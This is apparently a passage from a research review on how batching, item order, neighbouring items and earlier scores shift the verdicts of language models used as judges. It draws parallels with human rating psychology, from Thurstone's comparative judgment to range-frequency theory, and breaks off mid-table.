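Changing which neighbours an item has, as well as the order and slot, raises the flip rate from 20.6% to 21.9%. That difference of 1.3 points is about 6% of all flips. The same subtraction for slot gives 1.5 points, or 7%. Order alone accounts for 77%, after a correction that raises the table's 14.9% to about 17%. The remaining 10% is an interaction, because the effect of a slot depends partly on which neighbours surround it.

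Order accounted for 62–80% of the flips for every smaller model on both tasks, compared with 5–17% for the slot and 0–14% for membership. Reordering the same 25 items can therefore change many decisions.

The correction is necessary because the raw figure understates the effect of order. Keeping an item in its slot while shuffling the others is hard to do for all 25 items at once, so Xie and Alanwar did it for five slots per batch, including the first. Only 4.0% of decisions in the first slot changed when the neighbours moved, against 9.9–11.8% in the other four. The first slot accounts for a fifth of the measured items but only a twenty-fifth of a real batch, so its low rate counts too heavily in the raw figure.

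This affected a test that Xie and Alanwar had fixed in advance, which required membership to have an effect clearly above zero on at least two tasks for at least three models. The analysis as originally specified met this requirement, but it understated the order effect, so too much of the change was attributed to membership. With the first slot weighted correctly, only one model passed. Adding other items that happened to keep their slot brought the number back to three. Xie and Alanwar call the result borderline.

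A later experiment estimated the effect of batch membership much more precisely by having the five smaller models grade every batch of two partitions in nine different orders. The effect was small but clearly above zero for every model on both tasks. It limits what shuffling a batch and voting can achieve, because the neighbours stay the same in every order.

### Neighbours' texts and earlier verdicts

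The verdict in the first slot is stable and has no verdicts before it, which suggests that a judge's earlier verdicts account for part of the effect. Xie and Alanwar tested this by editing the model's answers while it was writing them.

They placed each of 200 target items per task among 24 random neighbours, once in the middle of the batch and once at the end. They stopped the model just before it wrote the target's digit, changed something earlier in the prompt or the answer, and read off the new probabilities for the digit. They isolated the effect of the earlier verdicts by replacing them with verdicts from another batch and keeping the neighbours' texts, and the effect of the texts by replacing those and keeping the verdicts. The ranges cover the five smaller models on harm and grading.

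| Edit before the target's digit | Target decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts from another batch | 7–23% |
| Neighbours' texts from another batch | 9–26% |
| Both from another batch | 9–22% |
| The model's own earlier verdicts, shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts lowered by one level | 8–54% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced by single-item verdicts on the same neighbours | 2–12% |
| Neighbours' texts replaced by a dash | 12–41% |
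| Target answered first | 6–22% |

The neighbours' texts and verdicts affect the target's verdict about equally. Lowering the neighbours' verdicts by one level usually changed more decisions than shuffling them, so the content of those verdicts matters too. Moving the target's verdict to the front of the answer, where no other verdict precedes it, still changed up to 22% of decisions.

The figures for texts and verdicts can't be added together. For GLM-4-9B on grading, swapping the verdicts changed 21% of decisions and swapping the texts changed 26%, but swapping both changed only 14%. One reason is that swapping only one gives the model verdicts that don't fit the texts, and this mismatch itself affects its decisions. In 8.7% of cases, the target's probability in both matched contexts was more than 0.2 higher, or more than 0.2 lower, than in both mismatched ones. In nearly all of these cases,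 the model was less certain in the mismatched contexts. The separate swaps therefore show that texts and verdicts can each change a decision, but not what share of ordinary flips each causes.

Jev 1.13, a closed model, provides separate evidence that the text of neighbouring comments is enough to change a verdict. Xie and Alanwar first noticed the problem in a moderation system for Chinese video comments built on this model. It reads 16 comments together but answers for each one separately, so it has no earlier verdicts to read. On two public test sets, batching comments changed 9.2% and 10.7% of its decisions compared with sending one comment per request. Two runs of the same batches differed on only 1.7% and 1.5% of decisions.

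Xie and Alanwar tested whether the judge was simply mixing up the comments. They quoted the target comment inside the question and checked whether the model could copy it word for word. The effect remained, so such mix-ups do not explain it.

### Why small shifts flip many decisions

Flip rates of 11–22% might suggest that the other items overwhelm the judge's assessment. They don't have to. Suppose each item has a hidden score, and the judge gives a positive decision whenever the score is above a threshold. Part of the score belongs to the item and part comes from its context in the batch. Let D be the share of the total variance that comes from the context. An item's scores in two random batches then have a correlation of 1 − D. If the scores follow a normal distribution and half of them lie above the threshold, the flip rate is

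$$\frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi}.$$

The formula has a geometric explanation. Suppose the items are points scattered evenly in all directions around a centre. A straight line through the centre separates the positive items from the negative ones in the first batch, and a second line does the same in the second batch. The angle between the lines is arccos(1 − D), which is zero when the two sets of scores agree perfectly and a right angle when they are unrelated. The items that flip lie between the lines, in two wedges on opposite sides of the centre. Together the wedges take up twice the angle out of a full circle of 2π, so the share of items that flip is the angle divided by π.

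If the context contributes 1% of the variance, 4.5% of decisions flip. If it contributes 10%, 14.4% flip. When the context's share of the variance, D, is small, the flip rate is close to √(2D)/π, so ten times the variance produces only about three times as many flips. An item flips if it lies close enough to the threshold to be pushed across. The number of such items grows with the distance that scores move, while variance grows with the square of that distance, so the flip rate grows with the square root of the variance. Even at D = 1%, the context's standard deviation is a tenth of the total, which is enough to flip a noticeable number of decisions.

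Fewer decisions flip when the threshold is far from the median, because fewer items lie near the threshold. If only 16% of items are positive, a small context effect flips about 60% as many decisions as it would with the threshold at the median.

The fitted values of D were 6–24% on harm and grading and 0.5–0.8% on stars. D was estimated from the flip rates, so the formula should reproduce them. A better test is how well the model predicts the share of items with mixed decisions across several batches, which it was not fitted to. For six batches, its average error was 0.4 percentage points. For fifteen, its prediction was 1.8 points too low, probably because context affects some items more than others, while the model assumes an equal effect on all.

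On the scale of hidden scores, order accounts for 42–69% of the variance that context adds, the slot for 9–32% and membership for 1–25%. Order's share of the flips is larger because flips grow with the square root of the variance and order is counted first, when a little variance flips the most decisions.

### Why accuracy hardly moves

AUROC falls roughly in proportion to D, not to its square root. Suppose a judge has an AUROC of 0.80 before any context effect. If context contributes 1% of the variance among items with the same human label, AUROC falls to 0.799, and if it contributes 10%, AUROC falls to 0.788. The 10% effect flips about one decision in seven but lowers AUROC by little more than 0.01, which a validation on a few hundred labelled items could easily miss. The drop is small because random shifts move some harmful comments down the ranking and others up, so most of their effect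 on AUROC cancels out.

For the larger models on harm, AUROC rose when they graded in batches. Qwen3-32B went from 0.760 alone to 0.815 in batches, although 14.6% of its decisions changed with how the comments were divided into batches. Most of the rise comes from having fewer ties, which lower AUROC. The four larger models put 36–52% of the comments on level 3 when grading alone, but only 21–39% in batches. Replacing the written digit with the probability-weighted mean removes the ties, and batching then changed AUROC by between −0.023 and +0.012 across both tasks. Someone who validated only the written digits would conclude that batching had improved the judge.

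This helps reconcile these results with the advice from Pipal and colleagues that batches of 25 to 100 are safe for most models. Their evidence is average accuracy, which can stay nearly the same while many labels change. They also tested different models on different tasks, so the open models' flip rates may not hold for theirs. They released the raw outputs, so anyone could count how many labels changed between single tweets and batches, though not between two batches of the same size.

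### Shifts in the share of items flagged

Batching can shift decisions in one direction as well as scatter them at random. On harm, Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of the comments when it graded them one at a time and 31% in batches, and Granite went from 59% to 43%. Three of the four larger models flagged fewer comments in batches, by 9 to 17 percentage points. If a platform switched to batches with such a judge, the share of comments flagged as harmful would fall sharply even though the comments had not changed. AUROC doesn't measure this shift because it depends only on how the items rank.

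A judge can flag the same share of comments alone and in batches, yet decide differently on individual comments. GLM-4-9B flagged 48% of comments both ways, but its decision changed for 16% of all comments.

The shift can affect some groups more than others. On a separate random sample of comments, Gemma-4-E4B flagged 58% of those that targeted a race when it graded them alone and 35% when it graded them in batches. GLM-4-9B flagged 49% of the same comments alone and 55% in batches. Xie and Alanwar give no margins of error for these group figures, so small differences between groups may be due to chance.

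An item's decision in one random batch could differ from its single-item decision by chance. To test whether chance explained all the differences, Xie and Alanwar graded every item in fifteen independent partitions and took the majority decision. If batching only added noise around the single-item decision, the majority would nearly always match it. One batch differed from the single-item decision on 16.0% of items on average, and the majority of fifteen still differed on 12.6%.

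Part of this difference arises because the models flag a smaller share of comments in batches. When Xie and Alanwar adjusted the threshold so that batch scoring gave as many positive decisions as single-item scoring, the average fell to 10.4%. The adjustment removed about half of the disagreement for Gemma-4-E4B and Granite on harm, but much less for most other models and tasks. Most of the difference is specific to individual items, so changing the threshold cannot correct it.

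None of this shows that the single-item decision is the right one. After the adjustment, it differed from the majority of thirteen batches about as often as the decision from another single batch did (10.4% against 11.0%), so in that sense grading an item alone is just one more context. Whether single-item verdicts are more accurate depends on the model and the task. Where the majority of fifteen batches disagreed with the single-item decision, the majority matched the human label more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of model and task, and 83% of the time in one of those four.

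### Smaller batches and larger models

Most of the changes in decisions remain when a batch is cut from 25 items to five, even though the model then has to process the instructions five times as often. With five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions on harm and grading differed from the decision made when the item was judged alone. The range was 11–20% with 25 items and 12–23% with 50.

A model can resist trivial changes in the prompt without being separable. In one comparison on harm within the Qwen3 family, renaming the keys changed 24.2% of decisions for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, and batching changed 24.0%. The corresponding figures were 3.2% and 12.9% for the 4B model, and 1.1% and 12.8% for the 8B model. On the main set of comments, batching changed 12.0% of decisions for Qwen3-14B and 17.0% for Qwen3-32B. The larger Gemma and GLM models were more stable between partitions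 than the smaller ones, but each family had only one larger model, so this doesn't establish a trend.

### Evidence from other judges

Hida and colleagues found similar changes when models screened studies for five software engineering reviews. Batching changed 5.6–26.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions and 1.3–14.0% of GPT-5-mini's, depending on the review.

Batching also raised or lowered the share of studies that each model included. The table shows these changes in percentage points.

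| Studies that belong in the review | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

When judging studies in batches, Llama included more of them if few belonged in the review and far fewer if about half did. In the review where about half belonged, 80 of the 300 decisions changed, 78 of them from inclusion to exclusion. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may tend to include a middling share of each batch. That would fit the behaviour of BatchEval's judge, whose scale shifted with the batch. But only one of the five reviews was close to balanced, so something else about that review could explain the drop. Telling the models the true share of relevant studies did not fix the problem.

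When Hida and colleagues added that extra sentence to the batch prompts, none of Llama's 6,642 decisions changed, so random variation probably explains little of the batching effect. The same sentence changed 0.9–9.3% of GPT-5-mini's decisions, and some of the smaller changes that batching made to that model's decisions may therefore be ordinary sensitivity to the prompt. Hida and colleagues used only one arrangement of the batches, so their figures can't show how much of the effect came from the particular neighbours.

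Judges can also respond to the same neighbours in opposite ways. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had several models rate answers to factual questions, with and without seeing other models' answers. Mistral-7B rated an answer higher when the others were all correct and lower when they were all wrong. Other judges did the reverse with the same answers, so no single correction for the quality of the neighbours could work for every judge.

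The strongest model in these tests is GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's latest. Frohmann and colleagues had it score search results and chatbot responses, several to a prompt, and then score them again in a different order. The sets of passages above the threshold overlapped by 0.707 on average, meaning that about 29% of the passages kept in at least one of two runs were missing from the other. GPT-5.4 ranked the passages better than any of the small models they trained for the task, but the most stable small model had a higher overlap, at 0.835.

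Frohmann and colleagues also used the scores to pick one preferred and one rejected response to each prompt, as a developer would when building training data. With GPT-5.4, reordering the responses changed that pair 48.9% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because nearly half of all pairs of candidates tied. The 48.9% comes from breaking ties by a rule that ignores the order in which the responses appeared. When tied responses were kept in that order, the pair changed 85.1% of the time. The figures also include some noise from repeated runs, because OpenAI's interface did not let the researchers set the temperature.

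Other work on leading models doesn't show how regrouping items affects verdicts either. Fagerberg and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but never regrouped the abstracts. To test this directly, researchers could have a current frontier model grade the same items in two random partitions and count the decisions that change, then compare that count with the number that change when one partition is repeated unchanged. They wouldn't need human labels.

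## How earlier scores and verdicts pull later ones

Xie and Alanwar found that editing a judge's earlier verdicts changes some of its later decisions, but their counts don't show the direction of the change. A judge that has just given three high scores might become more or less likely to give a fourth.

Research on people distinguishes anchoring from the contrast effect. Anchoring means that a score moves towards one the judge has already seen or given. For example, a judge that gives an essay 3.5 out of 5 when it sees nothing else may give it 3.1 if the prompt mentions that the essay got a 2 last time. The contrast effect means that a score moves away from the quality of other items. The same judge may give the essay 3.1 after reading four excellent essays, or 3.9 after reading four poor ones.

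The two effects are easy to distinguish in principle but tend to occur together. After a judge gives excellent essays high scores, the quality of those essays should lower its score for the next one, while the high scores themselves should raise it. An experiment that changes only the earlier essays therefore measures the sum of the two effects.

### A score left over from an earlier round

In many systems, a judge scores a draft and, if the score is too low, scores it again after revision. The old score often stays in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how the old score affects the new one. Eight judges scored 20 texts, such as summaries and answers to factual questions, on a scale from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. The texts were of moderate to good quality and stayed the same throughout.

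The prompt in the plain condition contained only the task, the text and the rubric. The revision condition added a statement that the text was a revision. The prior-score condition added that statement, an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. A random score carries no information about the text, so a judge that ignored it would give the same average in every condition. The table compares the prior-score condition with the plain one.

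| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 points |

The drop in average score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B. Newer models have since replaced all of these judges, but the two strongest drops came from commercial models rather than the small open ones.

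The revision condition was included because a judge might mark a text down merely for being a second attempt. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's scores averaged 5.00 in the plain condition, 4.80 when the prompt described the text as a revision, and 4.36 when it also included a prior score and an attempt number. The revision remark therefore accounts for 0.20 of the drop and the other metadata for 0.44. Kapetanovic and colleagues caution that the 0.44 can't be attributed to the prior score alone, because the attempt number was added at the same time. A prompt with an attempt number but no score would have separated the two effects.

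On the creative-writing task, a prior score of 1 pulled the new score no harder than a prior score of 3.9, though it should have if the judge anchors on the number. GPT-4.1 put 93% of its probability on a 5 in the plain condition and nearly all of it on a 4 in the prior-score condition, whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. On a summary, however, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by about 0.27.

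The judge seems to have treated any prior score below 4 as a sign that the text failed last time, which would explain the flat result better than anchoring does. The experiment can't settle this because it included no prior scores of 4 or more, so it doesn't show whether a high prior score would have raised the new one. Such scores wouldn't occur in the system it imitates, where accepted texts don't come back for revision.

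A second experiment gives better evidence of attraction. GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages, which people had already labelled, into three compliance categories. For 219 messages, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, while agreement with the wrong label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. The two changes are almost the same size, so the judge was drawn to the label it had been shown rather than just becoming more erratic. On another 222 messages, which an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it saw no earlier label and 11.3% when it saw the old one. It corrected 23.0% when the message was called a revision, about the same as with no earlier label.

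Telling the judge to disregard the metadata had mixed results. When the prompt included this warning, the random wrong labels had no effect on accuracy, which was 74.4% with or without the label. But on the summary, the total drop was as large as before (0.46 against 0.43), even though the size of the prior score no longer mattered. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. When the earlier score has no bearing on the new one, deleting it is simpler than telling the judge to ignore it.

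### Several scores in one answer

A judge's own earlier scores can also anchor its later ones. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had the 2023 version of GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, all in one answer and in that order. Its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts' scores. A summary can read smoothly and still get the facts wrong, but GPT-4's scores hardly reflected this.

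Stureborg and colleagues attribute the high correlation to anchoring, because the model's coherence score is already in its context when it writes the consistency score. That is plausible, but the correlation alone doesn't establish it. A judge that scored both qualities from one overall impression of a summary would give similar scores even in separate prompts. Sunkavalli measured this halo effect in essay marking.

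Changing the order of the scores tests this more directly. When GPT-3.5-Turbo scored coherence first, its agreement with the experts (Kendall's τ) was 0.400. When it scored coherence second, third and fourth, agreement was 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368. The summaries and the question were the same, so scoring coherence later made the score slightly worse, and the scores already written are the likely cause. But the loss is small, and GPT-3.5-Turbo is long out of date. Sunkavalli found that separate calls reduced halo in some newer judges too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites Stureborg and colleagues among its reasons for checking each criterion in its own call.

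### Strong documents first or weak ones first

In the cases so far, the earlier score was for the same item the judge was scoring. When the earlier material is about other items, the effect is usually the opposite.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested whether earlier search results affect the scores of later ones, using a design borrowed from a study of human assessors. They took 4 or 8 passages that people had rated 2 for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3. They made two batches, placing passages rated 3 before these in one and passages rated 0 before them in the other. The judge scored each batch in one answer. Since the later passages were identical in both batches, any difference in their scores had to come from what preceded them. The researchers repeated this 20 times for each of ten search queries. They called the effect threshold priming, on the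 idea that the early passages set the standard for the later ones.

The table shows how much higher the same passages scored after irrelevant passages than after highly relevant ones, averaged over the ten queries.

| Judge | 4 earlier, 4 later | 4 earlier, 8 later | 8 earlier, 8 later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 (also called GPT-4o in the paper) | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
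| Llama-2-13B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

A gap of 0.77 is about a quarter of the scale. On a query about the life cycle of the flea, GPT-4 gave the same eight passages an average score of 1.0 when they followed eight strong passages and 2.1 when they followed eight irrelevant ones. A user who kept everything rated 2 or above would have kept far fewer of the eight when they followed the strong passages.

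The effect sometimes reversed. On a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4 scored the later passages slightly higher after strong ones when there were four earlier passages (1.37 against 1.21 with four later passages, and 1.51 against 1.27 with eight). With eight earlier passages, it scored them lower after strong ones, as usual. The reversal was more common with Llama-2-70B, which gave significantly higher scores after strong passages on five of the ten queries when there were eight earlier and eight later passages. These included queries on legionella and on popular food in Switzerland, but not the Medicare query, so the query alone can't explain the reversals.

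Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that the reversals may be due to anchoring, where the judge's later scores stay high after it writes a run of 3s. Their data can't test this because they never varied the earlier scores separately from the earlier passages.

In a December 2025 follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the gap by telling GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama 3 models to imitate people with particular personality traits, because psychologists have linked some traits to weaker priming. They used 49 queries and eight combinations of batch length and passage quality. Low neuroticism reduced the gap in six of the eight combinations for every model. High agreeableness reduced it in all eight for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5-turbo.

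These counts show only whether the gap shrank, not by how much, and even with a personality that had no effect, the gap would shrink in about four of eight cases by chance. Among ten personalities, some would do well by luck. The study also didn't test accuracy, so a smaller gap may not mean more accurate scores.

### A history of yes and no

The accumulated-message study by Temkit made 84,088 calls to twelve models. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items, on whether code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was healthy. Each item appeared either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier answers, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Each judge answered ten times per condition.

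In 15.3% of cases, the judge's most common answer differed from its answer in a clean conversation. Temkit's main result is that conversation history shifted the answers by about five percentage points on average, towards the kind of answer that dominated the conversation and, overall, towards "no".

The size of the shift is better supported than its direction. Temkit's bias score is the change in the share of a target answer, compared with the clean conversation. The target is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after the other two. A negative score after a mostly-"no" history therefore means that the judge said "no" less often. Converting the scores into the share of "yes" answers gives this:

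| History | Average bias score | Change in the share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |
| Half and half | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Average | −0.054 | +8.9 points |

By this measure, every kind of history made the judges more likely to say "yes". The five-point figure is an average that counts shifts towards "yes" as positive in one condition and negative in the other two. Temkit's other evidence agrees with the converted figures. In a clean conversation about code, GPT-4.1 Nano gave the token for "yes" an average probability of 0.13, and every history raised it, including the mostly-"no" ones. In Temkit's examples of the largest shifts, GPT-4.1 Nano called comments inappropriate ten times out of ten in a clean conversation and appropriate ten times out of ten after a mostly-"no" history.

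The judges said "yes" about six points more often after a history of mostly "no" verdicts than after one of mostly "yes" verdicts. This is a contrast effect, in which judgments shift away from the earlier ones. But the verdicts in the histories were all correct, so a mostly-"no" history also contained mostly bad code, rude comments or unhealthy meals. The contrast could come from either the verdicts or the items.

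Some of Temkit's other findings do not depend on the direction of the shift. Mostly-"no" histories moved answers by 16.9 points and mostly-"yes" histories by 11.1, counting shifts in both directions as positive. Answers also moved more on uncertain items. The average bias score was −0.041 where a judge had given the same answer all ten times in a clean conversation, and −0.135 where its answers had been most divided.

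Five earlier questions had as much effect as fifty, though the token probabilities of Llama 3.2 3B kept changing between 5 and 50. Temkit has no data for fewer than five. Temkit also put five questions answered "no" at the start, at the end or throughout a balanced conversation of fifty, and found no difference. This is weak evidence about position, because a balanced history of fifty had already lowered the share of "no" by 30 and 45 points on the same code in the two models tested, so the five extra answers could add almost nothing.

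Any history seems to make the judge more lenient, and length is not the main reason. When Temkit filled the conversation with questions such as the capital of France, the 30-point shift fell to 5 and the 45-point shift to 18. A few correctly judged examples may show the judge what standard to apply. With no history, the judge leaned heavily towards "no" even though a third of the code samples were clearly good by Temkit's own labels, so it was probably too strict. The history may therefore have improved some verdicts, but this is untested because Temkit measured shifts and not accuracy.

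Missing answers make the size of the effect more uncertain. About 7% of the responses contained no clear "yes" or "no", most of them from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which often answered that it depends. Temkit reports an overall effect of −0.17 in Cohen's d, the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. Filling in every missing answer to weaken the effect as much as possible brings d to −0.025, almost zero, while filling them in the opposite way brings it to −0.32. Neither extreme is likely, because the missing answers would all have to change the effect in the same direction.

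### After an acceptance

Temkit supplied the earlier answers, but in ordinary batch scoring the judge produces them itself. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) examined how each of these verdicts relates to the next. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches. Every batch contained all 30 proposals in a new random order, so only the order differed between batches.

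Gemini accepted 66.6% of proposals that followed an acceptance and 73.0% of those that followed a rejection. Part of this 6.4-point gap arises because a proposal can't follow itself, so the other 29 include one fewer acceptable proposal after an acceptance than after a rejection. Even if the judge always gave each proposal the same verdict, the gap would be 1/29, or 3.4 points.

Li and Ding avoid the problem by estimating the quality of each proposal along with the effect of the previous verdict. In simplified form, their model is

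$$P(\text{accept})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta+\beta y+u)}},$$

where θ is the proposal's quality, y is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 if it rejected it, and u is how lenient the judge is in that batch. A negative β means that an acceptance makes the next one less likely. It was clearly negative for all three judges. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it was about −1.06, which means that a proposal with a 60% chance of acceptance after a rejection has only a 34% chance after an acceptance. Gemini's verdicts depended only on the one before, while Claude's depended on the previous three. The researchers then collected 100 new batches from each judge. Simulations from the fitted models predicted 34 of 36 patterns of this kind in the new verdicts to within their margins of error.

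This pattern may arise because the judge balances its verdicts, or because it compares each proposal with the one before. The statistical model can't separate these explanations because it controls for the quality of the current proposal but not the previous one. Accepted proposals are usually good, so the next proposal may do worse either because the judge has just written "accept" or because the proposal looks weak by comparison.

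### Verdicts or quality?

In these experiments, an earlier verdict on the same item pulled the new one toward it, while other items shown earlier, and their verdicts, mostly pushed it away. The reason may be that a previous score for the same essay is normally evidence about that essay, so a judge is often right to give it some weight. Scores for other essays aren't direct evidence about this one, but the essays themselves show what good work looks like. This hypothesis fits the results with random labels and most of the threshold priming results, but not Llama-2-70B's reversals. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* also complicates it, since good neighbouring items raised Mistral-7B's ratings but lowered those of other judges.

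The repulsion might come entirely from the quality of the earlier items, not from their verdicts. Suppose that good earlier items lower a later item's chance of acceptance by 10 percentage points and bad ones raise it by 10, while an earlier "accept" raises it by 5 and an earlier "reject" lowers it by 5.

| Earlier items | Judge wrote "accept" | Judge wrote "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −5 points | −15 points |
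| Bad | +15 points | +5 points |

A competent judge mostly accepts good items and rejects bad ones, so ordinary data come almost entirely from two of the four cells, −5 and +5. An analyst would see acceptance rates fall after an acceptance and conclude that each verdict pushes the next one in the opposite direction, although in this example it pulls the next one in the same direction.

To fill the other two cells, good items marked "reject" and bad items marked "accept", someone has to edit the judge's earlier verdicts before it continues. Xie and Alanwar made similar edits, but they counted only how many decisions changed, not in which direction. Repeating the edits and counting the changes in each direction would show whether a judge's earlier verdicts make its later ones more similar or more different when the quality of the earlier items is held fixed.

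## What happens when people do the scoring

Psychologists measured effects like these in people decades before language models were used as judges. Louis Thurstone proposed the oldest theory, which is about comparison, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He tried to explain why someone who compares the same two handwriting samples several times doesn't always prefer the same one.

Thurstone's answer is that an item makes a slightly different impression each time. The impressions of an item follow a normal distribution around its scale value S, with a spread σ that is larger for ambiguous items. The person prefers whichever item makes the better impression at that moment. If item 1 wins a share p of the comparisons, then

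$$S_1-S_2=z(p)\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2},$$

where z(p) converts the win rate into standard deviations (0 for 50%, 1 for 84%) and r is the correlation between the two impressions. If both items have the same spread and r is zero, the gap is 1.41 × z(p), measured in units of the spread. A gap of one unit then gives the better item 76% of the wins. The Bradley-Terry model does the same job with a slightly different curve.

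When samples differ in ambiguity, win rates can hide the size of the gap between them. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also by Thurstone, gives an example with three samples, A, B and C, whose spreads are in the ratio 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. If B is 1 unit better than A, and C is 1.5 units better than B, then B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B equally often, even though the second gap is 50% larger.

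Thurstone later wrote in *The Measurement of Value* that the law's unit is frankly subjective but that the method has formal checks of consistency. One check is that the gaps between items have to add up, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C equally often, A should beat C 92% of the time. If A beats C only 80% of the time, the simple version of the law doesn't fit.

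The correlation r matters most for the choice between scoring and comparing. A generous mood makes an annotator think better of both items, so r is positive and the mood cancels out when the items are compared. With a gap of one unit, raising r from 0 to 0.5 raises the better item's win rate from 76% to 84%. A contrast effect, in which a good item makes the other look worse, makes r negative, and at −0.5 the win rate falls to 72%. Thurstone expected contrast to be slight for complex things such as handwriting and stronger for lifted weights or shades of grey, but presented this as something to test.

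### One item in two ranges

Ratings on a scale also depend on the other items. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, explains how with range-frequency theory, which dates from the 1960s and which Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) applied to ratings of hypothetical students. The theory says that a rating is a compromise between two quantities:

$$J=wR+(1-w)F.$$

R is the item's place in the range, from 0 for the lowest item to 1 for the highest. F is the share of the other items that lie below it, and w is the weight on the range. The result is a number from 0 to 1, which the person converts to the task's scale.

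Suppose an essay of quality 60 is one of a set of five, w is 0.5, and the scale runs from 1 to 7.

| Quality of the other four essays | R | F | Rating of the same essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 50, 70, 80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 0, 50, 70, 80 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 4.75 |
| 40, 50, 70, 100 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 40, 50, 55, 80 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 4.75 |

One very bad essay stretches the range downwards and raises the rating by three quarters of a point, while one excellent essay lowers it by half a point. In the last row the range hasn't changed, but the essay now ranks above three of the others.

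Parducci tested the theory by having people turn over cards to win money and rate how satisfying each win was, from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents per card, mostly amounts near the top of that range. The other won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly amounts near the bottom. Both groups averaged 14 cents per card, but the first group's average rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4. With w at 0.5, the theory predicted 4.5 and 3.5.

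An average rating therefore depends partly on how the values in the set are distributed. The theory predicts that improving some items can lower the average. If half of the first group's 21-cent wins became 30-cent wins, people would earn more, but the predicted average rating would fall from 4.5 to 4.0 because all the other wins would look smaller.

Yes-or-no labels can also shift with the mix of items. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments in which changing how often blue items appeared changed which colours people called blue. Similarity ratings, which didn't require anyone to name a category, also changed with the mix of colours, so the effect may not be limited to how people use labels.

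### Early scores bunch together

Another problem with scoring items one by one is that the scorer doesn't know the range until the end. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, studied this with circles of five sizes. They chose an easy task so that mistakes would come from the scoring and not from difficulty seeing which circle was larger. Each of 240 online workers saw the five circles one at a time and said which tenth of the set each belonged to, from the lowest 10% to the highest. Workers couldn't go back, and accurate answers earned a bonus. Two workers saw each of the 120 possible orders.

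The average scores of the five circles were closest together in the first position and spread out later. The two smallest circles scored lower the later they appeared, and the largest scored somewhat higher. Workers seem to have avoided extreme scores at first in case more extreme circles were coming. But larger circles scored higher even when shown first, so workers had some idea of the range before they started. They had seen example shapes in the instructions, and a circle can't be larger than the screen.

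In a second experiment, 50 workers each scored ten circles, the last five of which were the same large circles for everyone. Workers who had first seen five small circles gave the large ones an average of 8.99 out of 10, while workers who had first seen the same five large circles gave them 6.78. Some difference was correct, because the instructions asked workers to score each circle by its place within the whole set. The right averages were 8 for the first group and 5.5 for the second, where every circle appeared twice, so the groups scored too high by about 1.0 and 1.3 points. The second group also scored the same circles lower the second time, with an average of 6.78 compared with 7.94 the first time.

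### Correcting for the order

Wang and Pananjady's model for such scores is

$$y_t=\frac{r_t}{t+1}+\varepsilon_t,$$

where t is the item's position in the sequence, r is its rank from the bottom among the items seen so far, and ε is noise. Without noise, the first item always gets 1/2, because there is nothing to compare it with. The second gets 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better.

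Bunching early scores near the middle in this way is sensible. Wang and Pananjady prove that if every order is equally likely, these scores minimise the expected squared error in estimating each item's final rank.

Problems appear when someone sorts the items by score. The table shows five circles, numbered from smallest to largest, in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2.

| Position | Circle | Rank so far | Score | Corrected list |
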